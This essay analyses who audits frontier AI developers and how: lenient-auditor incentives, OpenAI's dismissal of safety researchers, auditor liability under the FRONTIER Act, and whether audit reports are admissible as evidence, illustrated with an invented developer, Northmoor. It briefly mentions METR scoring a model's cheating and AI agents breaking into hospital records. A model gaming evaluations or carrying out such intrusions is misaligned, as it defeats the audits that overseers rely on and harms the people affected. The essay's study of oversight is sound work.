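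Some evidence beyond Scholl's article supports this account. Strobl and Xia, whose 2011 research Duflo and colleagues cite, compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

The need for a good reputation to win clients may not be enough to keep auditors honest. Scholl agrees that customers abandoned Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm of the fraudulent energy company Enron, but he says governments have since deliberately avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. The accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, were fined only $745,000.

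Scholl also expects customers to push less for strict audits in AI than in other industries. Someone who buys a building wants a strict fire inspector because he doesn't want it to burn down. A business that buys an AI system may prefer a lightly checked one with more features, since much of the damage from a disaster would fall on other people. Under the model Fathom favors, developers that opt in to verification would also get what Scholl describes as partial protection from liability. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* calls it "legal clarity." This benefit would make a certificate from a lenient auditor worth even more to developers.

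Scholl has the better argument about what would happen by default. Freedman relies on the threat of losing accreditation, but the same threat did little to change Gujarat's auditors until somebody began re-checking their work. Freedman concedes that accreditation could become a rubber stamp, but doesn't explain who would choose the verifiers or pay them. Fathom praises the FRONTIER Act, the stalled federal bill, because it would let the government revoke a verifier's license when its work "does not hold up in the field." By then, it could be too late to prevent a catastrophe. Freedman and Hadfield also point to Boeing as a company that can't decide alone whether its plane is ready to fly, but the 737 MAX crashes weaken that example.

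Verifiers assigned at random would no longer compete for clients, but they could still compete on accuracy. Scholl therefore goes too far when he argues that random assignment would destroy the competition that is supposed to improve their methods. The Gujarat scheme assigned auditors at random and paid the most accurate half 50% more per audit than the least accurate quarter. A regulator could also give the most accurate verifiers more work. Rewarding accuracy only works if the regulator can measure it. The regulator could easily check whether a verifier correctly counted late safety alerts, but could hardly score a verifier's estimate of the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened.

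### The OpenAI dismissals

Auditors depend on a developer's employees for information, so the developer can also influence an audit through those employees. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them linked their dismissals to contact with outside evaluators.

Korbak had been the technical point of contact for METR and Redwood Research when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni said the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organizations. He took this as an accusation of leaking its intellectual property, and denied sharing any. Understanding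 AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* reports that Wang wrote that OpenAI had cited her access to an executive's email as the reason. She wrote that she had received the access for recruiting work and had asked the company to remove it.

OpenAI says it fired the three for violating clear policies on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. In a statement included in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), the company cited a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, but didn't specify what it was. It also said each had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI suspected them of leaking the internal designs of its models to an outside safety researcher.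 Its security staff examined their phones and found that some of the researchers had set their messages to that person to disappear. This is consistent with a leak, but people also use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy. METR declined to comment on the firings.

It isn't clear from the public evidence who is right. OpenAI would be entitled to dismiss people who gave away its trade secrets, and it may have good legal reasons for not publishing the details. But employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell what is safe to tell an auditor, so they will probably say less.

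One of the researchers' fears was that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to drop METR. So far it has not, and METR was among the four assessors it signed in November. The researchers also asked OpenAI to specify how employees may work with outside safety organizations. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, calls clear rules on this "a key early test" for the company. Anthropic has given its own staff a clearer rule, telling them to share information with METR except in listed categories, such as model architectures. An audit contract could include a similar rule and also protect employees from punishment for answering questions within its scope.

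### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it helps prevent | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | A developer withholding fees from a strict auditor | A developer choosing a lenient auditor |
| Assignment by a regulator | Shopping for a lenient auditor | Bribes, careless work, pressure on the regulator |
| Re-checks | False or careless statements of fact | Bad standards and poor judgment |
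| Rotation | Long friendships and dependence on one client | The wish to please the next client |
| Freedom to publish | A developer burying a bad report | Reports that the auditor softened herself |

The evidence from Gujarat favors combining assigned auditors, a sufficient fee paid from a central pool, and re-checks. Duflo and colleagues argue that plants would still have shopped for lenient auditors if a central pool had paid the fee but the plants had chosen who audited them. Without a sufficient fee, assigned auditors could not have afforded to take the measurements. Without re-checks, they could have kept the extra money and invented the readings. If 20% of readings are re-checked, an auditor who invents five has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of having at least one re-measured.

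The Gujarat package cost about $1,300 per plant, and the researchers tentatively valued the benefits at $7,300. AI audits cost far more, but frontier developers could easily pay into a pool.

Assigning auditors to AI developers would be harder because so few organizations are qualified. A random draw might pick one that knows nothing about the developer's systems or is already busy with a competitor's. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when they need time to learn a client's business, as they would with frontier AI. California's officials have recommended that the state consider assigning evaluators, but no US law yet requires this for AI.

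A second team could re-check an AI audit by drawing a new sample of safety alerts, rerunning some tests and interviewing a few of the same employees. Google has proposed an organization that might do some of this. *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026) describes an industry-backed body under federal oversight that would set standards and verify voluntary audits. If developers controlled its budget or checklist, though, it could repeat the problem at Jensen Farms, where auditors faithfully applied a standard that required too little.

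The case for rotation is weaker. Gujarat's three-year limit didn't keep its auditors honest. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported mandatory rotation of financial auditors, but Congress left it out of its 2002 reform of the profession. Rotation could still help with embedded evaluators, who may come to see the company's employees almost as friends, as Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko. Replacing a whole team every few years would lose knowledge that took months to acquire, so it might be better for an evaluation organization to rotate individual staff.

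Developers can already give auditors the freedom to publish, without a new law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company could redact material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavorable. Edwards, the law professor, told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one." An outside arbiter who could read the full report would make Amodei's distinction more credible, because otherwise the company decides what counts as proprietary.

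Developers could also adopt some of the payment reforms by contract. Under a 2008 agreement with New York's attorney general, the credit rating agencies had to collect payment for their ratings upfront. A developer could pay its auditor's whole fee in advance, sign a three-year contract that it can't cancel, and let an outside body choose the auditor. The six companies that promised the White House they would hire auditors by December 31 could put these terms in their first contracts.

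## Who answers when an audit is wrong?

Assigned auditors and re-checks would catch some bad AI audits, but others would get through. If somebody then suffers a loss, the developer is the obvious one to sue, but they might also sue the auditor, especially if the developer has gone bankrupt. Courts have barely begun to consider how much care the auditor of a frontier model owes to anyone, so lawyers will argue from older cases about accountants and product testers.

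### Who might sue

The developer has the simplest claim, because it has a contract with the auditor. If a careless audit misses a flaw and the developer later has to withdraw its product, the developer can try to recover its losses. The auditor will reply that the developer created the flaw, and may point to a clause limiting damages to the audit fee. A developer might also sue over a report it considers too harsh. Brundage and colleagues worry that a company could sue an auditor over a good-faith report that hurt its share price or products.

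Investors and customers normally have no contract with the auditor, but they may say they relied on the report, for example when they lent the developer money or bought its software.

Injured people may never have seen the audit report. The people who died after eating melons from Jensen Farms had probably never heard of the firm that rated the farm's packing plant "superior." Because such victims can't claim that the auditor misled them, they have to argue that it took on a job meant to protect them and did it badly.

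### When the loss is money

American courts have been reluctant to let strangers sue auditors over financial losses. The classic case is the New York Court of Appeals' *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931). The accounting firm Touche had certified a balance sheet showing that Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer, had a net worth of just over $1 million, but the company was insolvent and had falsified its books. Touche knew Stern would show the balance sheet to banks and other creditors. Ultramares lent Stern money after seeing it, then sued Touche for negligence and fraud.

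Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo rejected the negligence claim. He feared that a single careless mistake could make accountants liable "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class." An auditor can't control how many people read a balance sheet or how much they lend because of it. Nine years earlier, Cardozo had let a buyer of beans recover from a public weigher whose certificate overstated the beans' weight. The weigher knew who would use the certificate and for which purchase, so his liability had an obvious limit.

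Cardozo allowed a new trial on the fraud claim against Touche. If an auditor certifies something without any genuine basis for believing it, the auditor is pretending to know it, and a jury may treat that as fraud.

The California Supreme Court gave fuller reasons for protecting auditors in *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1992). Arthur Young had audited Osborne, a portable computer maker that soon went bankrupt. The audited accounts showed an operating profit of $69,000 for 1982. The investors' expert found more than 40 deficiencies in the audit and believed that Osborne had lost over $3 million. The court nevertheless ruled that an auditor owes a general duty of care only to its client.

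The court reasoned that because the client controls its own accounts, making the auditor pay for every investor's losses could be out of proportion to the auditor's fault. Investors can protect themselves by hiring their own accountants or negotiating better terms. The court also doubted that wider liability would improve audits and thought it might make them scarcer and more expensive.

California auditors can still be liable to outsiders for fraud. They can also be liable for careless misstatements to people who rely on their reports in a transaction that the auditors meant to influence. The California Court of Appeal took this rule from *Bily* in *Arthur Andersen v. Superior Court (Quackenbush)* (1998). Suppose an AI auditor writes a report knowing that the developer needs it to close a sale to a particular hospital. If the report is carelessly wrong, that hospital could probably sue for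 its financial losses. Another hospital that downloads the report from the developer's website probably could not sue.

### When someone is hurt

Courts are more generous to people who suffer physical harm. One opinion reprinted in *Economic Harm*, a collection of readings on tort law, applies ordinary negligence principles when a professional's carelessness injures a third party, and narrower rules when the loss is financial.

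The most relevant principle is in section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law. It applies to someone who undertakes a service, paid or unpaid, that he should recognize as necessary to protect other people or their property. If he does it carelessly and physical harm results, he can be liable in any of these situations:

- His carelessness increased the risk.
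- He had taken over a duty that his client owed to the victim.
- The client or the victim relied on his work.

Because the rule covers unpaid services, METR could not escape it merely by auditing for free.

*Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.* (1969) shows how a company can become responsible for a product it neither made nor sold. Hanberry bought shoes that carried *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal of approval and was injured when she slipped on a vinyl floor. She alleged that the shoes were dangerously slippery and that the magazine had endorsed them without proper testing. A California appeals court allowed her to sue the publisher, Hearst, for negligent misrepresentation because Hearst had presented itself as having examined the shoes and had used the seal for its own profit. But the court refused to impose strict liability, so she still had to prove that Hearst had been careless.

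Hanberry said she had relied on the seal, but many victims of AI systems will not have seen any audit. An English case, *Perrett v Collins* (1998), is closer to their position. A passenger was injured when a kit-built aircraft crashed, and the Court of Appeal held that the inspector who had certified the aircraft as fit to fly owed the passenger a duty of care, whether or not the passenger had read the certificate.

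### Which rule suits an AI auditor?

The reasons in *Bily* are persuasive when an investment fund loses money on a developer's shares, but much weaker when a chatbot's safeguards fail and a user injures himself. The user could hardly have hired his own auditor, and the number of people physically injured does not grow just because more people download the report.

One of the court's reasons still has some force, since the developer controls the model and most of the evidence about it. But lack of control does not always excuse a professional. In *Beacon Residential etc. Assn. v. Skidmore, Owings & Merrill*, homeowners sued architects over designs that allegedly made their homes unsafe. The California Supreme Court let the claim proceed even though the architects had not made the final construction decisions.

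Section 324A is therefore the better rule for physical harm, and *Ultramares* and *Bily* are better for purely financial losses. Cyberattacks can cause both. If an AI agent shuts down a hospital's equipment, a patient's death is physical harm, but the hospital's loss is purely financial if it only has to pay its staff overtime. Courts may disagree about whether deleted patient records count as damaged property.

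Even people with physical injuries would often lose a suit against an auditor. An auditor hired to check whether a developer followed its safety framework can argue that she never undertook to make the model safe. Overlooking a flaw usually does not increase the risk, and an auditor who gives a second opinion does not take over the developer's own duty. The victim's best argument will often be that someone relied on the auditor. Suppose the developer's managers canceled their own tests of six-hour conversations because the auditor had promised to run them, but she tested only ten-minute ones. Her carelessness would have removed a protection that users might otherwise have had.

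The victim must also prove that a careful audit would have prevented the injury. Suppose such an audit had an 80% chance of finding the flaw, the developer then had a 75% chance of repairing it in time, and the repair had an 80% chance of preventing the injury. If each figure assumes that the previous step succeeded, the overall chance is 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.8, or 48%. The victim would narrowly fail to show that a careful audit would probably have prevented the injury.

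### The immunity in Congress

Congress could override much of this case law. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have required large frontier developers to hire licensed IVOs. The *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office describes the IVOs as "immune from claims of loss from an AI model they have audited." Taken literally, that would protect an IVO whether it overlooked defective self-harm safeguards or a model's ability to help build a biological weapon.

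Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the sponsors later broke up the draft and moved its safety provisions into the FRONTIER Act. The new bill kept the immunity, although the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026) does not mention it.

Section 5(q) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) protects a licensed IVO from all claims for loss related to "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" of a model it assessed. As in Illinois, the thresholds are more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in property damage. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's willful misconduct.

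| What happens | Could someone sue the IVO? |
|---|---|
| The IVO carelessly misses a flaw, and an unsupervised AI agent's cyberattack kills 60 people | No |
| The IVO deliberately hides the flaw, and the attack kills 60 people | Yes, but only by proving willful misconduct |
| The IVO deliberately hides the flaw, and the attack causes $2 billion in property damage but injures nobody | No |
| The IVO carelessly misses a weak safeguard, and one user dies | The immunity does not apply, so ordinary law decides |
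| The IVO accurately reports a flaw, and the developer sues because its shares fell | The immunity does not apply, so ordinary law decides |

The bill is less clear about near misses. If an attack that could have killed 60 people kills 40, lawyers could argue over whether a catastrophic risk has "materialized."

Proving willful misconduct would be very difficult. The bill borrows its definition from a federal law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. The IVO must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowingly without justification, and in disregard of an obvious risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh any benefit. Recklessness is not enough. Victims would have to prove their case by "clear and convincing evidence," a higher standard than most civil cases require. They also could not get the IVO's emails in discovery until the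 court had ruled on any timely motion to dismiss, so they would have to describe deliberate wrongdoing before seeing most of the evidence.

The immunity does not cover every auditor. The bill also requires ordinary annual compliance audits, and the firms that perform them would not need an IVO license or get this protection. It is unclear whether subcontractors would be protected. They must "stand in the place of" the IVO and accept its obligations, but the immunity clause names only the IVO. A small biosecurity firm that tested one part of a model might therefore be easier to sue than the large IVO that hired it.

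An IVO could still lose its license, the penalty Fathom has praised. One ground for revocation is that a model it verified failed to reach an acceptable level of safety, unless the IVO identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. The bill also prohibits IVOs from knowingly making material misrepresentations, but its fines for violating the assessment rules apply to developers. Prosecutors could probably charge an IVO that lied to the government under existing criminal law. Neither a prosecution nor the loss of a license would necessarily compensate the victims.

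The bill does not give developers the same immunity, so victims could still sue them, although a bankrupt developer might not be able to pay.

The worst feature of the immunity is that it protects an IVO from lawsuits by people harmed by its careless decision to pass a system, but still lets a developer sue over an honest failing result. An auditor worried about lawsuits would have another reason to be lenient.

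### Would liability make audits better?

The argument for liability is that an auditor who might have to pay for a mistake will check more carefully. Readers would also have more reason to trust a report if the auditor had money at stake. In *Bily*, the California Supreme Court was not convinced by the argument that liability would lead to more thorough audits and that clients would bear much of the extra cost.

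An AI auditor could owe damages far larger than her fee. Suppose she charges $500,000 and has a one-in-1,000 chance of being held liable for a $1 billion loss. Her expected liability is $1 million, twice her fee. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors with little capital may refuse to examine the highest-risk systems, where an independent opinion would be most useful. If small auditors withdrew, developers would have even fewer auditors to choose from.

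Other auditors might stay but decline to say whether a safeguard works, and list so many assumptions that no finding could be wrong. Statutory rules on what a report must contain make this harder but can't force an auditor to reach a useful conclusion.

Unlimited liability would not necessarily make a small audit firm more careful than limited liability would, because the firm can't lose more than it has. If it has $5 million in assets and no insurance, a $50 million judgment would bankrupt it just as a $5 billion one would. Full immunity, however, would remove the incentive to be careful that comes from having that $5 million at risk. It would do the same for large consulting firms, which could afford to pay much more.

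### Insurance, caps and good faith

Insurance could let a small auditor pay a large claim, and an insurer might charge more to an auditor with sloppy methods. But the usual policies may not fit this work. Professional liability policies often exclude bodily injury, and general business policies often exclude professional services, so an auditor with both might still have no cover if a careless audit led to a death. Professional policies commonly cover only claims made while they are in force. If an auditor closed in 2030 without buying extended cover, its old policy might not pay for a lawsuit filed in 2033.

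Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers have begun to exclude AI-related harms from their policies, while others offer specialized cover. The FRONTIER Act does not expressly require IVOs to carry insurance. Insurers usually refuse to pay for deliberate wrongdoing, so victims who won under the bill's only exception might be able to collect only from the IVO's own assets.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead of choosing their own independent verification organizations (IVOs). An insurer could lose its own money if it underestimated the danger, so it would have more reason to be strict than an auditor who wants to keep a client. Insurance would probably work best for moderate harms that happen often enough for insurers to set prices from past claims. Brundage and colleagues doubt that it is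 as well suited to the fundamentally uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

A cap on damages would make an auditor's risk easier to insure. The cap would have to come from legislation, because a clause in the auditor's contract with the developer can't normally bind injured people who didn't sign it. If the cap were $20 million and an attack killed 60 people, each family would receive about $333,000 from the auditor. That is too little, but the families could still sue the developer, and the auditor would have a strong reason to do the work properly.

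Protection could also depend on good faith. Brundage and colleagues want legal safe harbors for auditors who follow established best practices, disclose problems responsibly and do not misuse sensitive information. They oppose blanket immunity and any arrangement that leaves neither the developer nor the auditor liable. If a dispute arose, a court could then decide whether the auditor had met the conditions. Detailed professional standards would make this easier, since an auditor can't reliably prove she followed best practice until people agree on what it is.

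The FRONTIER Act's immunity is much broader than this. It would protect even a reckless IVO, unless it committed willful misconduct. A better law would stop developers from suing over honest findings, but let people with physical injuries sue careless auditors for damages up to a cap, with compulsory insurance to cover those damages.

Developers can provide some of this protection now. They can promise in the contract not to sue the auditor over findings made in good faith. They can also agree to pay any damages the auditor owes to people outside the contract, but that promise would be worthless if the disaster that caused the damages also bankrupted the developer.

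## Can an audit report be admitted as evidence?

Whether an injured person sues the developer or the auditor, jurors can consider an audit report only if the judge admits it. The judge rules separately on each thing a party wants to prove with the report, so the same paragraph can be admissible for one purpose but not another.

In the invented Northmoor example, a hospital alleges that an AI agent running on Tern 4.2 broke into its records on October 10, 2028. The auditor, Miriam Castell, later reported that Northmoor had released that version without required cyberattack tests and that employees had opened some intrusion alerts late.

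Suppose the hospital sues in federal court, where the Federal Rules of Evidence apply. Most states have similar rules. Whoever offers a document must usually persuade the judge that it more likely than not meets the conditions for admission. The Supreme Court set that standard in 1987. In May 2026, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts amendments for the federal courts, proposed adding it to the text of Rule 104. In deciding whether the conditions are met, the judge can consider inadmissible material unless it is privileged. She might therefore use the audit report to decide whether other evidence is reliable, even if the jury never sees the report.

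### Relevance and unfair prejudice

Under Rule 401, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. Evidence of the skipped tests easily meets this low standard in the hospital's case. A family suing because a user of Tern harmed himself would have trouble meeting it, since the auditor did not examine self-harm safeguards and a missing cyberattack test provides almost no information about them.

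Rule 403 lets the judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its value as evidence. The family might want the report mainly because it makes Northmoor look careless in general, which is the kind of prejudice the rule is meant to prevent. The phrase Northmoor relies on, "substantially complied," could mislead jurors in the company's favor if they took it for an official ruling that the company had obeyed the law. The judge could have the phrase blacked out or explain to the jurors how little it means.

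*An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) surveys reported decisions on how courts treat technical standards in injury lawsuits. The dispute was often over whether the evidence would help or mislead the jury. The answer depended on what a lawyer wanted the standard to prove, whether it covered the defendant and the risk in question, and whether it reflected what people knew at the time. The sample was relatively small, but the point about timing clearly applies to AI. A safety framework that Northmoor wrote in 2031 would be poor evidence of what a reasonable developer did in 2028.

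Rule 407 also limits how the hospital can use the fact that Northmoor restricted the tool on November 2, three weeks after the break-in. The rule bars evidence of later repairs when a party offers it to prove negligence or a defect, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make them. If Northmoor denies that such a precaution was feasible, the hospital could still use the restriction to show that it was.

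### Showing that Northmoor had been warned

An audit report is an out-of-court statement, so it is hearsay when someone offers it to prove that its contents are true. But if a plaintiff offers it only to show that the developer received a warning, the report is not hearsay, because it doesn't matter for that purpose whether the warning was accurate.

The hospital can't use this argument, because the break-in happened five months before Castell signed the report. But suppose an agent running on Tern also breaks into a clinic's records in May 2029, and Northmoor takes a week to open the alert. The clinic could offer the March report to show that Northmoor knew its employees were opening alerts late. The clinic would have to prove that Northmoor had received the report, which should be easy if the company had posted a redacted copy on its website.

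The clinic still needs other evidence that the May alert went unread. The judge can tell the jurors to treat the report only as a warning, and she may refuse to admit it if the clinic is really asking them to believe its contents. In *Goldsmith v. Commissioner*, a tax case, the government offered interview reports and questionnaires from a corporate audit committee's investigation, arguing that their mere existence corroborated the committee's methods. The court answered that the documents were generally irrelevant to that issue unless their contents were true.

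A developer can make the same kind of argument. If the March report had praised the alert system, Northmoor could offer it in the clinic's case to show that its managers had an honest reason to leave the system alone. Northmoor could not use a report from March 2029 to explain what its managers believed in October 2028.

### Northmoor's own words

The hospital wants jurors to accept the report as true and believe that Northmoor skipped the tests. Rule 801(d)(2) helps with part of this, because a party's own statements are not hearsay when its opponent offers them. The rule also covers statements that the party has adopted as its own and statements its employees made about their work while they were employed there.

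Northmoor's managers told Castell that they had considered the new tool a minor change. The hospital can use that statement against the company, but the jurors would be reading Castell's written account of it, which is a separate out-of-court statement and must also be admissible. The simplest solution is to call Castell to testify about what the managers told her.

The summary that Illinois requires Northmoor to post is Northmoor's own statement, so the hospital can use it directly. But Northmoor has not obviously endorsed the full report by posting it, since the law compels the company to do so. An email in which the head of safety wrote "the auditor is right about the alerts" would be much better evidence that Northmoor had adopted the finding.

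If Castell was as independent as Illinois requires, the hospital probably could not show that she was Northmoor's agent, even though the company hired and paid her. The hospital's argument would be stronger if Northmoor's lawyers had rewritten her findings, but the report would then be less useful to everyone.

Rule 801(d)(2) allows a statement to be used only against the party that made it, so Northmoor can't use the rule to introduce its own managers' excuses. But if the hospital reads the two deviations to the jury, Rule 106 lets Northmoor require any other part of the report that the jurors should, in fairness, consider at the same time. Since December 2023, Rule 106 has allowed this even over a hearsay objection. A plaintiff who quotes the bad findings may therefore also have to let the jurors see the words "substantially complied."

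### Is an audit report a business record?

The most promising hearsay exception is for business records, in Rule 803(6) of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Someone with knowledge must have made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time of the events. The business must have kept the record in the course of a regular activity, and making such records must have been its regular practice. A witness or a written certificate must confirm that the record meets these conditions. The other side can still have the record excluded by showing that its source or preparation is untrustworthy.

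The Supreme Court read an earlier version of the exception narrowly in *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943). After a fatal collision at a railroad crossing, the train's engineer gave a railroad official a signed statement. The engineer died before trial, and the railroad offered his statement in its own defense. The railroad made such reports regularly, but the Court held that this didn't qualify the statement for the exception, because the reports' "primary utility is in litigating, not in railroading."

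The closest precedent for an AI audit is probably the Ninth Circuit's *Paddack v. Dave Christensen, Inc.* (1984). The trustees of two benefit funds for carpentry workers suspected that an employer was paying in too little. They hired the accounting firm Touche Ross to check whether the employer had complied with its labor agreements, and the accountants reported a shortfall of about $26,000. The trustees sued and offered the audit reports as proof.

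The appeals court held that the reports were not business records. Neither the funds nor the employer had such audits done regularly. The reports also did not count as Touche Ross's own business records, because this was a special audit prompted by suspicion. If they did count, any firm could produce "business records" that courts would have to admit. The trial judge had also found that the accountants prepared the reports in anticipation of litigation, which the appeals court considered enough reason to exclude them.

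A developer's annual audit under the Illinois law would be easier to defend, because the law requires it whether or not anyone suspects a problem, and its main purpose is to inform the public and state officials. But the court's worry about firms manufacturing their own evidence applies to AI auditors too. Castell also got much of her information from Northmoor's employees, who did not work for her and had reasons to make the company look good. METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack looks more like *Paddack*, because it was a one-time inquiry into a known incident that was likely to lead to a lawsuit.

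Even if the report qualifies, the judge may exclude its opinions. The exception expressly covers opinions, but Olson, in a note for the UC Law Business Journal, found that courts had routinely excluded them. In 1979 the federal Court of Claims began refusing expert appraisals unless the appraiser testified about her qualifications. According to course materials from Indiana University, an opinion in a business record must meet the usual requirements for opinion testimony, including an adequate factual basis within the record. A factual finding such as "Employees opened four of 60 alerts late" therefore has a better chance of being admitted than a conclusion such as "Northmoor substantially complied."

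The hospital often won't need the exception, because it can use the report to find Northmoor's own records. The release log and the alert records were made at the time by people doing their jobs, and they are also Northmoor's statements. If Northmoor still has them, the hospital should offer them instead of Castell's description of them.

Northmoor faces the same test if it offers the report to prove that it took care. *Palmer* is a bigger problem for Northmoor than for the hospital, because the railroad in that case was also offering a favorable document that it had arranged to have made. A judge has less reason to suspect a document when the injured party offers it against the company that paid for it. If Northmoor had ordered an extra audit after the hospital complained, and had chosen the questions, it would struggle to show that the report was an ordinary business record.

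Courts have disagreed about how much to trust a developer's evidence about its own product. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, by Cen, Ismael and Zheng, compares two criminal cases about TrueAllele, a program that analyzes DNA samples. A California court refused to let the defendant examine the source code, partly because published studies had already validated the program. A New Jersey court granted access after noting that the program's developer had written six of the seven studies himself and that the seventh acknowledged his involvement. The New Jersey court had the better argument, because a defendant can't test a developer's evidence using only more of the developer's evidence. Both cases were about access to software, not hearsay, but a plaintiff could make the same argument against an audit that relied on Northmoor's own test results.

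English civil courts mostly avoid disputes over whether hearsay is admissible. Under the Civil Evidence Act 1995, they do not exclude evidence merely because it is hearsay, and the judge, who usually sits without a jury, decides how much weight to give it.

### Could a private auditor count as a public office?

Rule 803(8) has a more generous exception for public offices. In a civil case, it admits an office's factual findings from a legally authorized investigation unless the other side shows they are untrustworthy. Grossman and Shapiro explain in *The Admission of Government Fact Findings Under Federal Rule of Evidence 803(8)(C)* that the person who wrote the findings does not have to appear at trial.

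The Supreme Court read this exception broadly in *Beech Aircraft v. Rainey* (1988). After a Navy training plane crashed and killed both people on board, their spouses sued the manufacturer. The manufacturer offered a Navy investigator's report that gave pilot error as the most probable cause. The spouses objected that this was an opinion, not a factual finding. The Court held that the exception also covers conclusions and opinions, as long as they are based on a factual investigation and are trustworthy. In judging trustworthiness, courts may consider how promptly the investigator worked, the investigator's skill, whether there was a hearing, and any motive to favor one side.

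An auditor under the Illinois law almost certainly doesn't qualify for this exception. The developer chooses her, pays her and receives her report. When the developer sends the state a redacted copy, the state receives a private document but makes no findings of its own.

An independent verification organization (IVO) would not become a public office just because California designated it or Congress licensed it, any more than a doctor becomes one by getting a medical license. An IVO would have a stronger claim to be one if a state agency assigned it to the developer, set its questions and formally adopted its findings. Legislators who want courts to treat audit reports as public findings should say so in the statute.

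Courts and rulemakers tend to take these categories literally. Rule 902 treats sealed and signed records from many government bodies as authentic without other evidence, but it doesn't list federally recognized Indian tribes. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8–1 in May to recommend adding them, after prosecutors in some recent cases tried and failed to use tribal records as business records.

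If an attorney general investigated Northmoor and published her own conclusions, her report could qualify even if she relied partly on the audit. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is a government body, so its evaluations have a much stronger case for qualifying than METR's. A developer might still argue that a voluntary test was not an investigation authorized by law.

A report can be unreliable even if a government agency wrote it. The Ninth Circuit's *Jensen v. EXC Inc* (2023) concerned an Arizona police report on the cause of a road accident. The trial judge had let the defendants' lawyer bring out the report's opinions to challenge the plaintiffs' experts. According to the court staff's summary, the appeals court held that this was a mistake because the author's qualifications were unknown and the report relied uncritically on selected witnesses' statements. An audit will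 be easier to use against an opposing expert if it names its authors, describes their qualifications and addresses the evidence against its conclusions.

### Would an AI audit pass the Daubert test?

If Castell testifies to her opinions, Rule 702 applies. She must be qualified, and the side that calls her must show that her specialized knowledge will help the jury, that she had enough facts, that her methods are reliable and that she applied them reliably to this case.

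The leading case is *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which two families blamed a drug for morning sickness for their children's birth defects. The Supreme Court rejected an older test, under which expert evidence came in only if specialists generally accepted the method. It told judges to consider several factors instead:

- whether someone can test the method, and has done so
- whether other specialists have reviewed and published it
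- its known or potential error rate, and any standards that control how people use it
- whether specialists generally accept it

No single factor is decisive. In 1999 the Court extended this approach to experts who are not scientists. According to a Federal Judicial Center guide for judges, the rules leave trial courts broad discretion. Two judges could therefore reach different conclusions about the same auditor.

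Castell's finding about late alerts should pass easily. She chose the 60 alerts at random, and anyone with the records could draw another 60. Sampling is a standard method with a calculable margin of error. But her finding doesn't show whether anyone opened the hospital's alert late, so the judge could exclude it if the hospital offers it to prove that.

Her tests of Tern 4.2 are harder to defend. Northmoor has retired the model, and its lawyers will object that nobody can check her results. She would need to show which version she tested, with what prompts and tools, and how she scored the answers. Scoring can change a result substantially. METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, varied widely depending on how METR counted cheating. A judge would have good reason to keep an estimate that depends so heavily on scoring from a jury.

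Nobody knows how often AI auditors overlook a dangerous flaw. Researchers could estimate this by planting flaws in test models and counting how many the auditors miss. Even a rough estimate would give judges more information than they have now. If auditors missed two of 20 planted flaws, the observed error rate would be 10%, though with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%.

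Standards and general acceptance are the weakest points, because frontier AI auditors lack detailed, agreed criteria. This will matter more in states such as California and Illinois, which still ask whether specialists generally accept a new scientific technique. Castell could therefore have more trouble in the state whose law required her audit than in a federal court. Hurwitz and Lu expect AI standards to enter trials mainly through expert witnesses, who will use them to explain what precautions were possible.

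The hospital most wants Castell to give the opinion that earlier tests would have prevented the break-in. Northmoor ran the tests on October 30 and restricted the tool three days later. If it had run them by the release date, September 12, and reacted as quickly, it would have restricted the tool by September 15, which was 25 days before the break-in. Castell could explain this reasoning and the assumption behind it. She probably couldn't say that the restriction would have stopped this agent unless she had studied how it got in.

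A judge might also stop her from testifying that Northmoor "complied with the Act," because judges, not experts, normally explain the law to jurors.

### Why the auditor will often have to testify

The hospital could hire its own security expert and ask him to rely on the audit. Under Rule 703, an expert may rely on inadmissible information if experts in the field would reasonably rely on that kind of material, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Experts FRE 703*. But the hospital could show an inadmissible audit to the jurors only if its value in helping them evaluate his opinion substantially outweighs its prejudicial effect.

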